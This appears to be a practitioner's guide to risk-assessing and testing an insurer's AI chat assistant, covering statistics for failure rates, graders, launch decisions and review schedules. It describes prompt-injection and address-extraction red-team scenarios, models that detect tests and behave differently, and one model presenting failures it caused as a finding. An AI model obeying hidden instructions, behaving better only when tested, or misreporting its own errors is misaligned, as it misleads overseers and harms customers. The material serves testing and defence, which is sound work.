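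In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), people judged 93% of AI-generated risks to be correct. But agreement between people checking the same risks was only 25% on a standard measure, so the 93% depends heavily on who did the checking. The choice of model also matters, since *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) found that hazard analyses varied more than threefold in thoroughness between models from five vendors.

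Evidence is mixed on how closely AI models' risk estimates match those of human experts. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that models generally rated cybersecurity risks lower than experts did. One of the largest gaps was for incomplete inventories of a company's equipment, which the experts rated as a much higher risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by contrast, AI estimates of probabilities in a ransomware scenario were within 6% of the experts' on average. But the AI estimates were less consistent, and sometimes implied that an AI system that could do a harder task would help attackers less than one that could do only an easier task. Models may do better when experts have already broken a scenario into narrow steps, but two studies with different methods aren't enough to establish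 that.

The insurer should therefore use AI only to add items to its list, never to remove them. Claims handlers should write their own list before they see a model's, so that the model's list doesn't limit what they think of. The team can then ask two models from different vendors for anything missing, and a person should decide on every addition and rating.

### The insurer's risk register

These are six of the rows that the insurer might have before testing. The figures are illustrative.

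| Failure and cause | Harm | Safeguards now | Estimate per year | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says a loss is covered when it isn't, because the search misses an exclusion | Customer pays for repairs, about €2,000 | Link to the clause; nobody knows how many customers open it | 7,300 wrong answers; 73 customers lose money | Product manager |
| Says a loss isn't covered when it is, because the model reads an exclusion too broadly | Customer never claims | Message that the customer can still claim; not yet tested on customers | Unknown; needs a survey | Head of claims |
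| Overstates the excess, the part of a loss that the customer pays, because an old document is still in the collection | Customer doesn't claim for a small loss, about €60 | None | 9,000 customers lose money | Product manager |
| Gives a customer's new address to a former partner, because the lookup tool returns the whole record | Harassment or violence | Filter, which doesn't cover joint policies | Probably very few | Head of IT |
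| Follows instructions that a dishonest builder has hidden in a report, because the model receives the report together with the question | Customer trusts a false statement of cover and pays the builder | None | Unknown; attachments are new | Head of security |
| Gives a routine answer to a customer in distress, because staff step in only when someone asks for a person | Customer in danger gets no help | Staff available on request | 730 conversations, at one in 10,000 | Head of customer service |

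The insurer writes "unknown" where it has no estimate, in line with NIST's advice to document what it cannot measure. A guess of "2 out of 5" would have hidden the fact that the insurer had no estimate.

### Why multiplying scores can rank risks wrongly

Many companies would now multiply a likelihood score by a severity score for each row, as the UK toolkit does. A grid of such scores is called a risk matrix. Suppose the insurer uses this scale:

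| Score | Cases per year | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 | Under €100 |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | €100 to €1,000 |
| 3 | 10 to 100 | €1,000 to €10,000 |
| 4 | 100 to 1,000 | €10,000 to €100,000 |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Over €100,000 |

Two rows from the register then come out in the wrong order:

| | False promise of cover | Overstated excess |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who lose money | 73 | 9,000 |
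| Loss per customer | €2,000 | €60 |
| Score | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Total loss per year | €146,000 | €540,000 |

The false promise of cover has the higher score, but the overstated excess costs customers nearly four times as much. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that such scores only rank things, like places in a race, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. Most steps on the insurer's scale represent a tenfold increase, which multiplying the scores ignores. Adding the scores would still give a tie at 6, because each band covers such a wide range that a failure affecting 1,100 customers gets the same 5 as one affecting 9,000.

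Krisper gives an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox, based on a US military standard. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week but gets a medium rating, while a leak of ten pounds once a week gets a high one.

A team that can choose between "10 to 100" and "100 to 1,000" cases in a risk matrix has already made a numerical estimate, and it loses information by turning the estimate into a 3 or a 4. Krisper, whose group develops a quantitative tool, recommends keeping real quantities and writing them as ranges. Matrices are usually defended as simple and usable with little data, but ranges can also account for missing data by being wider.

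Suppose the insurer's team is 90% sure of each of these ranges for false promises of cover:

- between 0.5 and 2 conversations in 1,000 contain one
- between 0.5% and 3% of those customers act on it
- each of them loses between €1,000 and €4,000

Multiplying the three lowest values gives about €18,000 a year, and multiplying the three highest gives €1.75 million. All three are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so Krisper recommends a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each range and multiplies the three, thousands of times over. If the three quantities are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about €47,000 and €675,000, and roughly one in ten is above €500,000. An executive can decide whether that risk is acceptable, which is hard to do with a score of 9.

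The ranges also show what to investigate. The share of customers who act on a wrong answer is the least certain estimate, with a highest value six times its lowest. A survey of customers would therefore narrow the range of the total most. Testing will narrow the range of the failure rate.

Ranges can be guesses too, so the insurer should start from its own records of complaints and refused claims. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly starts from how often comparable events have happened, then has an expert review each scenario. It also falsified three of twelve estimates before sending them to one reviewer. The insurer could do the same to check whether its reviewers are reading closely.

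Risks of severe or irreversible harm should be left out of this calculation and put in a separate group, and each needs a tested safeguard before launch, however rare the harm seems. If the insurer put a price on a former partner finding someone's new address, the low expected number of cases could push that risk to the bottom of the list. The safeguard for this risk is simple. The lookup tool can leave out the address, because the assistant doesn't need it to explain a policy.

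## Testing before launch and deciding whether to launch

The insurer's risk register contains unchecked estimates, such as one false promise of cover in 1,000 conversations. Testing replaces some of them with measurements. The model's published scores are a poor guide to how it will do in one particular product, so the team can't rely on them instead of testing, even though that would save weeks.

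### Why published scores are not enough

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It also gave six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, tasks from its own work and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met that standard, not even the two ranked highest on the index. A high rank therefore does not show that a model can do a particular job well enough.

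Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models rather than with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Open-ended work also exposes other weaknesses in models. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

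The software around a model also changes its score. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter for its provider, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The insurer's prompt, search and filters are another set-up. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's safety with that of other models, it used generic software without the protections its own products normally have. That made the comparison fairer, but the result doesn't measure the safety of OpenAI's products or the insurer's.

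An average can also hide how well a model does at the task a builder needs. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Some benchmarks are unreliable. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that of eight benchmarks Epoch reviewed in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge four. Other benchmarks don't cover the product's domain. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) present a benchmark of the domains they consider most valuable, and they deliberately left out insurance.

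Published scores can still help the insurer pick two or three models to try. After that, it has to test the finished assistant on its own policies.

### Defining a failure and choosing the questions

The team first needs a rule for what counts as a failure, precise enough that two claims handlers would apply it the same way. For the insurer, the rule could be "The answer states or implies that the policy covers a loss it excludes, given the facts the customer has mentioned." The team also has to settle borderline cases in advance. For example, "This is probably covered" should count as a failure when the loss is excluded, because a customer with a wet ceiling may rely on it and order repairs.

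The rule for counting failures can change the result more than the choice of model does. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) collected 9,000 answers to 90 risky prompts from each of two small open models and counted failures in three ways.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
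| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| The same, plus gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma's failure rate is 2.5 to 11 times as high, depending on the definition. A team that chose its definition after seeing these numbers could make the gap look large or small.

The test questions matter as much as the rule. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test without failures puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless its questions resemble real ones, because all the failures could come from kinds of questions the test left out. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The prompts may still resemble real attacks, but the comparison could not show this because it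 used a sample of ordinary queries.

The insurer's years of emails and call transcripts are a better source of test questions than a public benchmark. The team can remove the personal details but should keep the spelling mistakes. Some test conversations should run over several messages, with the important fact coming late. Claims handlers should write down the correct answer before they see the assistant's. The team should run every question through the whole product, including the search, the lookup tool and the filters.

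A random sample will contain few questions on rare topics. If one conversation in 500 concerns an empty house, 3,000 random conversations include about six of them. The team should therefore test such topics separately and weight the results. Suppose the assistant wrongly promises cover in 30 of 100 questions about empty houses. Those questions make up 0.2% of the traffic, so this fault alone adds

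0.30 × 0.002 = 0.06%

to the overall failure rate, or 12 false promises a day.

The team cannot estimate the failure rate from questions it has already used to improve the assistant. An assistant that passes after ten rounds of adjustment may do well only on those questions. The insurer could begin with 300 questions, including the 100 about empty houses, to find and correct the common faults. It would then test the version it intends to launch on 3,000 new questions.

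### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the assistant answers 600 questions without one false promise. That does not mean its failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance that n of them in a row contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

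For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper. For 600 clean conversations, the upper limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. If the true rate were higher, 600 clean conversations in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

| Clean conversations | 95% upper limit | Failures a day at that limit | Time to read the answers |
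|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 15 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 100 | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 1,500 hours |

So even after 600 perfect answers in testing, the assistant could still make 100 false promises a day. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 55% chance of getting through 600 without a failure. To rule out failure rates above one in 10,000, the insurer needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure, which would take one person 200 working days to read.

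Kaur argues that the value of a safety benchmark depends on how rare the failure is, and disagrees with some critics' conclusion that benchmarks are close to worthless. At the usual 5% significance level, 299 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, and seven of the eight test sets Kaur examined are at least that large. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 or more takes 2,995 such trials, and none of the eight sets has that many.

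When a test does find failures, the team should report an interval instead of a single percentage. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, reports 13 failures in 360 human-rated cases. That is 3.61%, with a 95% interval from 1.94% to 6.10%, so the true rate could plausibly be about half the measured rate or well above it. The exact upper limits for the insurer's 3,000 questions are as follows.

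| False promises found | Best estimate | 95% upper limit | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 20 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 32 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 42 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 52 |

### Why ten answers to one question are not ten tests

An assistant's outputs vary, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Repeating questions finds such failures. Broadwater gave 90 prompts to four models, first three times each and then 100 times each, always with the temperature at zero. With three answers per prompt, the models' average safety scores were between about 0.77 and 0.99. With 100, every model failed at least once on more prompts, and failures appeared in many more risk categories. Part of this increase is automatic, since asking more often gives a model more chances to fail, and the models tested were older or small. Still, the results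 show that a prompt that looks safe after three answers can later produce a bad one.

Repeats are not independent, however. If the search misses the exclusion for empty houses, it will probably miss it all ten times, and if it finds the clause, all ten answers may be right. Ten repeats therefore say little about the other questions that customers will ask. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with this formula, which Kaur applies to AI tests:

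effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of repeats per question, and ρ measures how closely repeats agree. It is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different ones, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. If the insurer asks 300 questions ten times each and ρ is 0.5, its 3,000 answers are worth about as much as

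3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 545

independent ones. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of about 0.55% instead of 0.1%. Kaur warns that this is a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figure. If there are no failures, the team cannot estimate ρ at all. The cautious choice then is to count only the 300 distinct questions, for an upper limit of 1%. Ten paraphrases of one question cause the same problem.

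Published results often omit the information needed to make this correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported failures on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt but counted failures by prompt, so readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 answers failed, which is the more relevant figure for users because they receive individual answers.

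The insurer should spend most of its reading time on answers to different questions, and repeat the most dangerous questions to look for occasional failures. Broadwater found that estimates for a prompt settled after roughly 20 to 50 repeats. Asking the ten riskiest questions 30 times each would produce 300 answers, which would take two working days to read.

### Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

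A language model can grade 30,000 answers in an afternoon, but it will miss some failures and flag some good answers. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes. If r is the true failure rate, the share of answers it flags is

flagged = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for r gives a correction that dates from 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI graders:

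r = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the insurer's grader looks for any factual mistake about a policy, however small, and flags 3% of answers. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the true rate is

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78 ≈ 1.3%

Out of 30,000 answers, the grader would flag 900. About 308 of these would be real mistakes and 592 would be false alarms. It would miss another 77 mistakes.

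The corrected figure is only as accurate as the two numbers that go into it, which the insurer has to estimate from answers that people have already graded. If the grader wrongly flags four of 200 good answers, its estimated specificity is 98%, with a 95% interval from about 95% to 99.4%. With everything else unchanged, the true failure rate could be between zero and about 3%.

The correction is nearly useless for rare failures. A grader with the same accuracy would flag 2.00% of answers if the assistant never made a false promise and 2.08% if it made one in every 1,000 conversations, a difference too small for any realistic calibration to detect. The insurer should instead use the grader to sort answers and have claims handlers read everything it flags. Reading 900 flagged answers takes 45 hours, compared with 1,500 hours for reading them all. The claims handlers should also read a random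 sample of the unflagged answers to look for missed failures. By the rule of three, even if a sample of 600 contains no failures, there could still be about 145 among the other answers that the grader passed.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a grader's accuracy can depend on which model's answers it grades. He measured accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. A second grader scored 0.53 and 0.18. In one subject, applying a single calibration to both models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. The models that wrote the answers were small, and a stronger grader may be more consistent. Still, the insurer should calibrate its grader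 on its own assistant's answers and recalibrate if it changes the assistant's model.

It is sensible to use a grader from another vendor, because one that runs on the assistant's own model may make the same mistakes. Human graders also make mistakes. The raters in *PresenceBench* agreed on 99.72% of safety ratings, but interpreting a policy exclusion is probably harder. Two claims handlers should grade the same few hundred answers independently. If they often disagree, the rule for what counts as a failure needs rewriting.

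### Models that recognise tests

A test is misleading if the model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using each model's internal activity.

Testers often check a model's written reasoning before its answer for signs that it recognizes a test, but newer models may not mention this. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When the institute asked the models after a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, while Opus 4.5 did so in 11.0%.

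Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to add the symbol "§" to its answer whenever it judged that a prompt was a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for predicting from the model's internal activity whether the symbol would appear, and none worked reliably. Builders who rent a model couldn't use these methods anyway, because they can't see its internal activity.

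How much recognition changes a model's behaviour is less clear. Some of the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review found safer behaviour when models recognised a test, while another found at most small effects on answers. The risk looks smaller for a question about water damage than for a request to help with a crime, where the model has been trained to refuse. (Recognising a test would also not give the model a clause that the search had missed.)

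The insurer can reduce the risk with little effort by making its tests look like ordinary use. The trained model marked 99.7% of questions from a standard multiple-choice exam as tests, but only 14.8% of real users' conversations. Test messages should therefore come through the same chat window as customers' messages, and neither the prompt nor the account name should contain the word "test". If the assistant does clearly worse with its first real customers than it did before launch, it may have recognized the tests, or the test questions may have been unrealistic.

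### What adversarial testing adds

Random customer questions will almost never include an attack. In structured adversarial testing, often called red teaming, people try to make the product fail. They choose a harm from the risk register, decide what an attacker would know and be able to do, and keep adjusting their approach based on the results.

For the insurer, one tester could play a dishonest builder who hides an instruction in white text in a repair report. Another could play a former partner who shares a policy and wants the other policyholder's address, first asking for it directly and then asking the assistant to "confirm the contact details". A third could ask about a burst pipe and mention in passing that they feel despair, to see whether anyone steps in. This kind of testing finds chains of events missing from the register and shows how much effort an attack takes.

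Adversarial testing does not produce a failure rate. If testers succeed in 17 of 200 attempts, that does not mean 8.5% of conversations will go wrong, because the testers chose messages they thought likely to succeed and nobody knows how often real customers will send anything similar. The attempts are also not independent. Kaur counts an expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, as having run one trial. A second trial requires another person to start again without knowing what the first one tried.

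A testing campaign that finds nothing is informative only if the testers would probably have found a weakness had there been one. Kaur recommends measuring this on a system with a known weakness. The insurer could give its testers a copy of the assistant whose lookup tool still returns addresses. If they don't extract an address from that copy, their failure to extract one from the real version means little.

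How often they raise false alarms matters too. Suppose testers break nine in ten unsafe products, but also report breaking one in ten safe ones. When such a team finds nothing, the odds that the product is unsafe fall by a factor of nine:

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

If testers report breaking 85% of safe products, perhaps because they count every odd reply as a success, then finding nothing reduces the odds that a product is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. Many companies publish the share of attacks that succeed, but readers could not tell from that figure how often testers wrongly report breaking a safe product.

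The team should fix the cause of each successful attack, then add the attack to a permanent set of tests. Blocking the exact sentence that worked is rarely enough, since an attacker can rephrase it.

### From results to a decision

The insurer should set its limits before it sees any results. For losses that it can repay, it can work backwards from money. It expects 7.3 million conversations a year and assumes that one misinformed customer in 100 spends €2,000 on repairs. If it is willing to pay up to €300,000 a year for false promises, the highest acceptable failure rate is

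300,000 / (7,300,000 × 0.01 × 2,000) ≈ 0.2%

With 3,000 questions, one false promise gives an upper limit of 0.16% and two give 0.21%. The pass mark is therefore at most one.

This test can fail even an assistant that is within the limit. An assistant with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 conversations, which is acceptable, would pass only 20% of the time, while one with a rate of one in 10,000 would pass 96% of the time. A larger test would reject fewer acceptable products, but the conversations would take longer to read.

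The evidence required for launch should depend on how much a bad launch would cost compared with a needless delay. Kaur's rule is to launch if the probability that the product is unsafe, multiplied by the cost of launching an unsafe product, is no greater than the probability that it is safe, multiplied by the cost of a needless delay. If a bad launch would cost ten times as much as a needless delay, the odds that the product is unsafe must be no higher than one to ten. Suppose the insurer starts with even odds and wants to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. It would need about 4,600 clean conversations if a bad launch cost ten times as much as a delay, and about 9,200 if it cost 100 times as much.

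The risk register has six failures, and each needs its own limit. These results are illustrative.

| Failure | Limit set before testing | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises cover that doesn't exist | At most 1 in 3,000 questions | 1 | Accept, and honour the answers |
| Says a loss isn't covered when it is | Message about claiming always appears; 45 of 50 customers understand it | Always appeared; 41 understood | Reword it and try it on 50 new customers |
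| Overstates the excess | No outdated documents in the collection | 2 found | Remove them and rerun the questions |
| Reveals an address to a former partner | Lookup tool never returns an address | None in its code or output | Accept |
| Follows instructions hidden in a report | None of 5 testers succeeds | 3 succeeded | Launch without attachments |
| Misses a customer in distress | Staff take over in all 100 test conversations | 4 missed | Add a second filter and test it on new conversations |

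An average of these results would be meaningless, since good answers about the excess don't make up for failing to notice four customers in distress. The insurer can also launch only part of the product. Leaving out attachments removes the risk from hidden instructions and inconveniences customers little.

The residual risk includes the remaining false promises, estimated at about €49,000 a year, or about €231,000 if the failure rate is at its upper limit. Both figures assume that 1% of misinformed customers act on the answer. The team thought this share could be as high as 3%, which would raise the upper figure to about €690,000, more than twice what the insurer was willing to pay. Testing the assistant can't determine the share, so the executive who signs the decision should see both upper figures.

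A full assessment needs an independent reviewer. In a standard assessment, someone from outside the product team should still spend a day or two trying to prove the result wrong. This reviewer should regrade 100 answers without seeing the first grades, and check that nobody changed the limits or dropped awkward questions after the results came in. They should also confirm that the tested version is the one about to go live, since teams often make a final improvement to the prompt after testing. The executive should receive the objections in the reviewer's own words, with the product team's replies beside them.

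### Launching with incomplete evidence

The insurer can't find out before launch exactly what customers will ask, or how many will act on a wrong answer. But delaying the launch also affects customers, because those who could have had a quick answer at night have to wait for the call centre, whose staff also make mistakes. If staff wrongly promised cover in 1 of every 200 calls, holding back an assistant that probably makes this mistake less often would not protect anyone.

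Launching with gaps in the evidence is defensible under these conditions:

- The company can detect the possible harm and repair it.
- The first release is small, and someone has the authority and the means to stop it.
- More testing before launch would not answer the open question, or would cost more than the harm it could prevent.
- A named person has written down what is missing and when the company must know it.

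It is not defensible for severe or irreversible harm that the company could have prevented. The former partner's case shows why testing alone would not be enough for such harm. If the assistant revealed an address once in a million conversations, testers would need about three million conversations without a leak to rule out that rate. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger tests. Here, that evidence is that the lookup tool no longer passes addresses to the model.

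A staged release limits the harm while the insurer collects what is missing.

| Stage | Conversations a day | Length | What staff read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of customers | 200 | 15 days | Everything, by the next day |
| 10% of customers | 2,000 | 15 days | Flagged conversations and 200 random ones |
| All customers | 20,000 | No end date | A continuing sample |

Reading 200 conversations a day takes ten hours of work, but it lets staff phone a misinformed customer the next morning, often before any repairs begin. Even at the upper limit of 0.16%, the first stage would produce only about five false promises. The insurer should choose the 1% at random rather than use employees or volunteers, who would ask different questions. To decide whether to move to the second stage, it can use the same pass mark as before, at most one false promise in 3,000 conversations. Using real questions this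 time removes most of the doubt about whether the test resembled actual use.

### The baseline record

The baseline is the recorded version of the product, with its test results, to which the assessment applies. Someone who wasn't involved should be able to rebuild that version and repeat the tests. The insurer's record should contain:

- the exact model name, endpoint, settings and test dates
- the system prompt, the filters, the tools with their permissions, and a copy of the policy documents
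- every test question with its correct answer, the assistant's answer and the grade
- the definition of each failure, the number of failures, the number of distinct questions and repeats, and the interval
- the grader's model, instructions, sensitivity and specificity
- the attacks that testers tried, including those that failed
- the limits and the date on which the insurer set them
- the reviewer's objections, the accepted risks and the signed decision, including anything still unknown

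Recording the number of failures and trials takes little effort, but few companies publish these counts. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave exact figures for both. A finding of "no significant problems" doesn't help someone who later has to compare a new version with the old one.

The insurer should also keep several hundred test questions that the product team never sees. If the team knows all the questions, it may adapt the prompt to them without meaning to, and the assistant's score will rise even if the answers customers get are no better.

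## How often to reassess on a schedule

The insurer's baseline describes the assistant as it was on the day of the tests. Six months later, staff may have edited the policy documents, customers may be asking about different things, and the provider may have changed its servers. A scheduled review is a reassessment done after a set time. A trigger is a change or event, defined in advance, that requires a reassessment regardless of the schedule. Most organisations need both, and they have to choose whether the interval between scheduled reviews is the same for every product, such as a year, or depends on the risk.

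### The yearly review at US banks

US bank supervisors began with a fixed interval and dropped it 15 years later. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the statistical models that banks use for lending, pricing and similar work. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. Under its version, FDIC (2024), banks should review each model "at least annually" to see whether it works as intended and whether the existing checks are sufficient. They should also fully validate every model "at some fixed interval" of their choosing.

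The yearly review could be short, since a bank might only confirm that its earlier work was still valid. Full validation was much more work, covering the model's design, its monitoring and a comparison of its outputs with what later happened.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a bulletin for banks with up to $30 billion in assets, reports that some banks had read the "fixed interval" for validation as a year. Even small banks with simple models had carried out full validation annually, whether or not their risks justified it. The OCC told them that the guidance had never required this, and that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for choosing a reasonable interval of its own. The bulletin gives no figures for how many banks did the extra work or how many faults they found. It shows that a flexible rule can become a yearly routine, but not whether the routine was worthwhile.

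The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. Under it, the timing and frequency of validation depend on a model's purpose, its method, how often and how much it changes, the limits of the data and other practical constraints. A bank generally still validates a model before first using it. If the bank urgently needs to start sooner, it should consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely.

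*Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, notes that the guidance no longer includes a required validation interval or yearly approval of policies by a bank's board. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

### Generative AI and the missing request for information

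None of this settles how often to review a product like the insurer's assistant, because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that plan and act with tools) as "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left these systems out because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, not necessarily because it needs no governance. The guidance supports that reading, since it tells banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for whatever it excludes. SR 26-2 is therefore not evidence that a generative product can safely skip a yearly review.

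The agencies promised to ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, but they have probably not done so yet. In April, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the request would come "in the near future", and in June The Daily Record (2026) still described it as planned. It does not appear in OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, though that list covers only one of the three agencies and skips two bulletin numbers. A September consultation on banks' relationships with outside suppliers is a separate document.

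The OCC did publish its framework for examiners on 4 November, which applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adapt how often it checks a system to four things:

- the potential consequences of a failure
- how fast the system changes
- how much its outputs vary for the same input
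- how far it relies on suppliers' models or on models that are continuously updated

The last three are reasons to reassess most products built on a rented model more often than a traditional credit model. However, the framework creates no requirements for banks, and the OCC expects to update it regularly.

### Review intervals in privacy and AI law

| Rule | Set interval | After a change |
|---|---|---|
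| US bank guidance, 2011 to April 2026 | Review at least yearly; full validation at an interval the bank chooses | Validate material changes |
| SR 26-2, since April 2026 | None | Timing depends partly on how often and how much the model changes |
| California's privacy regulations | Review at least every three years | Update within 45 days of a material change |
| Colorado's AI law, from January 2027 | No annual impact assessment | Developer notifies deployers of material updates |
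| GDPR, Article 35(11) | None | Review at least when the risk changes |

California's privacy regulations require a risk assessment before a business starts certain uses of personal data, such as selling it or using automated technology to make significant decisions about people. Under section 7155, as published by the state's privacy agency, CPPA (2026), the business must then review the assessment at least every three years. If a material change raises the risks or weakens the safeguards, the business must update the assessment as soon as feasible and within 45 calendar days. For processing that was already under way when the regulations took effect, the first assessment is due by the end of 2027. An executive must attest, under penalty of perjury, that the business has done its assessments.

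The 45-day period for updating the assessment starts on the date of the change, even if the business hasn't noticed it. Suppose a provider alters a model without notice, and the business checks its product only every 90 days. If the change is equally likely to fall on any day, about half the time the business will find it more than 45 days later and miss the deadline. Checking every 30 days would always leave at least 15 days to update the assessment.

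Colorado's 2024 AI law required risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. The 2026 amendments removed both, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). The governor signed the new version on 14 May, four weeks after the bank supervisors abandoned their own yearly rule. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

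The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, focuses more on notice and records. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about things like jobs, loans and insurance. Developers of these systems must tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time. Public release notes are enough only if the developer also notifies each deployer directly. Deployers must keep for at least three years the records needed to show compliance, which may include version numbers and change logs. A notice gives a deployer good reason to reassess, but the law sets no date for reassessment if the notice never arrives.

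Article 35(11) of the GDPR also sets no interval. An organisation must review, where necessary, whether its processing still matches its data protection impact assessment, at least when the risk changes. It can only do this if somebody is in a position to notice the change. The insurer could meet this duty more reliably by reviewing on a schedule.

### Compliance with New York City's yearly audits

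New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

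The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Neither source measured whether employers repeated their audits each year or whether the audits reduced bias. But both suggest that a yearly audit requirement achieves little if those it covers can exempt themselves and nobody checks. The same could happen inside a company, so the insurer should have someone outside the product teams keep the list of products and their review dates.

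### What a longer interval costs

Suppose a fault appears in the assistant and nothing except the next scheduled review will find it. If the fault is equally likely to begin on any day, it runs for half the interval on average:

expected errors = errors per day × interval in days / 2

A fault that causes ten errors a day therefore causes about 1,825 errors under yearly review, 450 under 90-day review and 5,475 under California's three-year maximum.

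The insurer can compare the cost of these errors with the cost of looking for them. Each false promise of cover costs €20 on average (1% of €2,000), so ten a day cost €200 a day. Suppose a short review costs €3,000 (five working days at €600 a day) and one such fault appears each year.

| Interval | Cost of reviews per year | Errors before detection | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
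| 365 days | €3,000 | 1,825 | €36,500 | €39,500 |
| 180 days | €6,100 | 900 | €18,000 | €24,100 |
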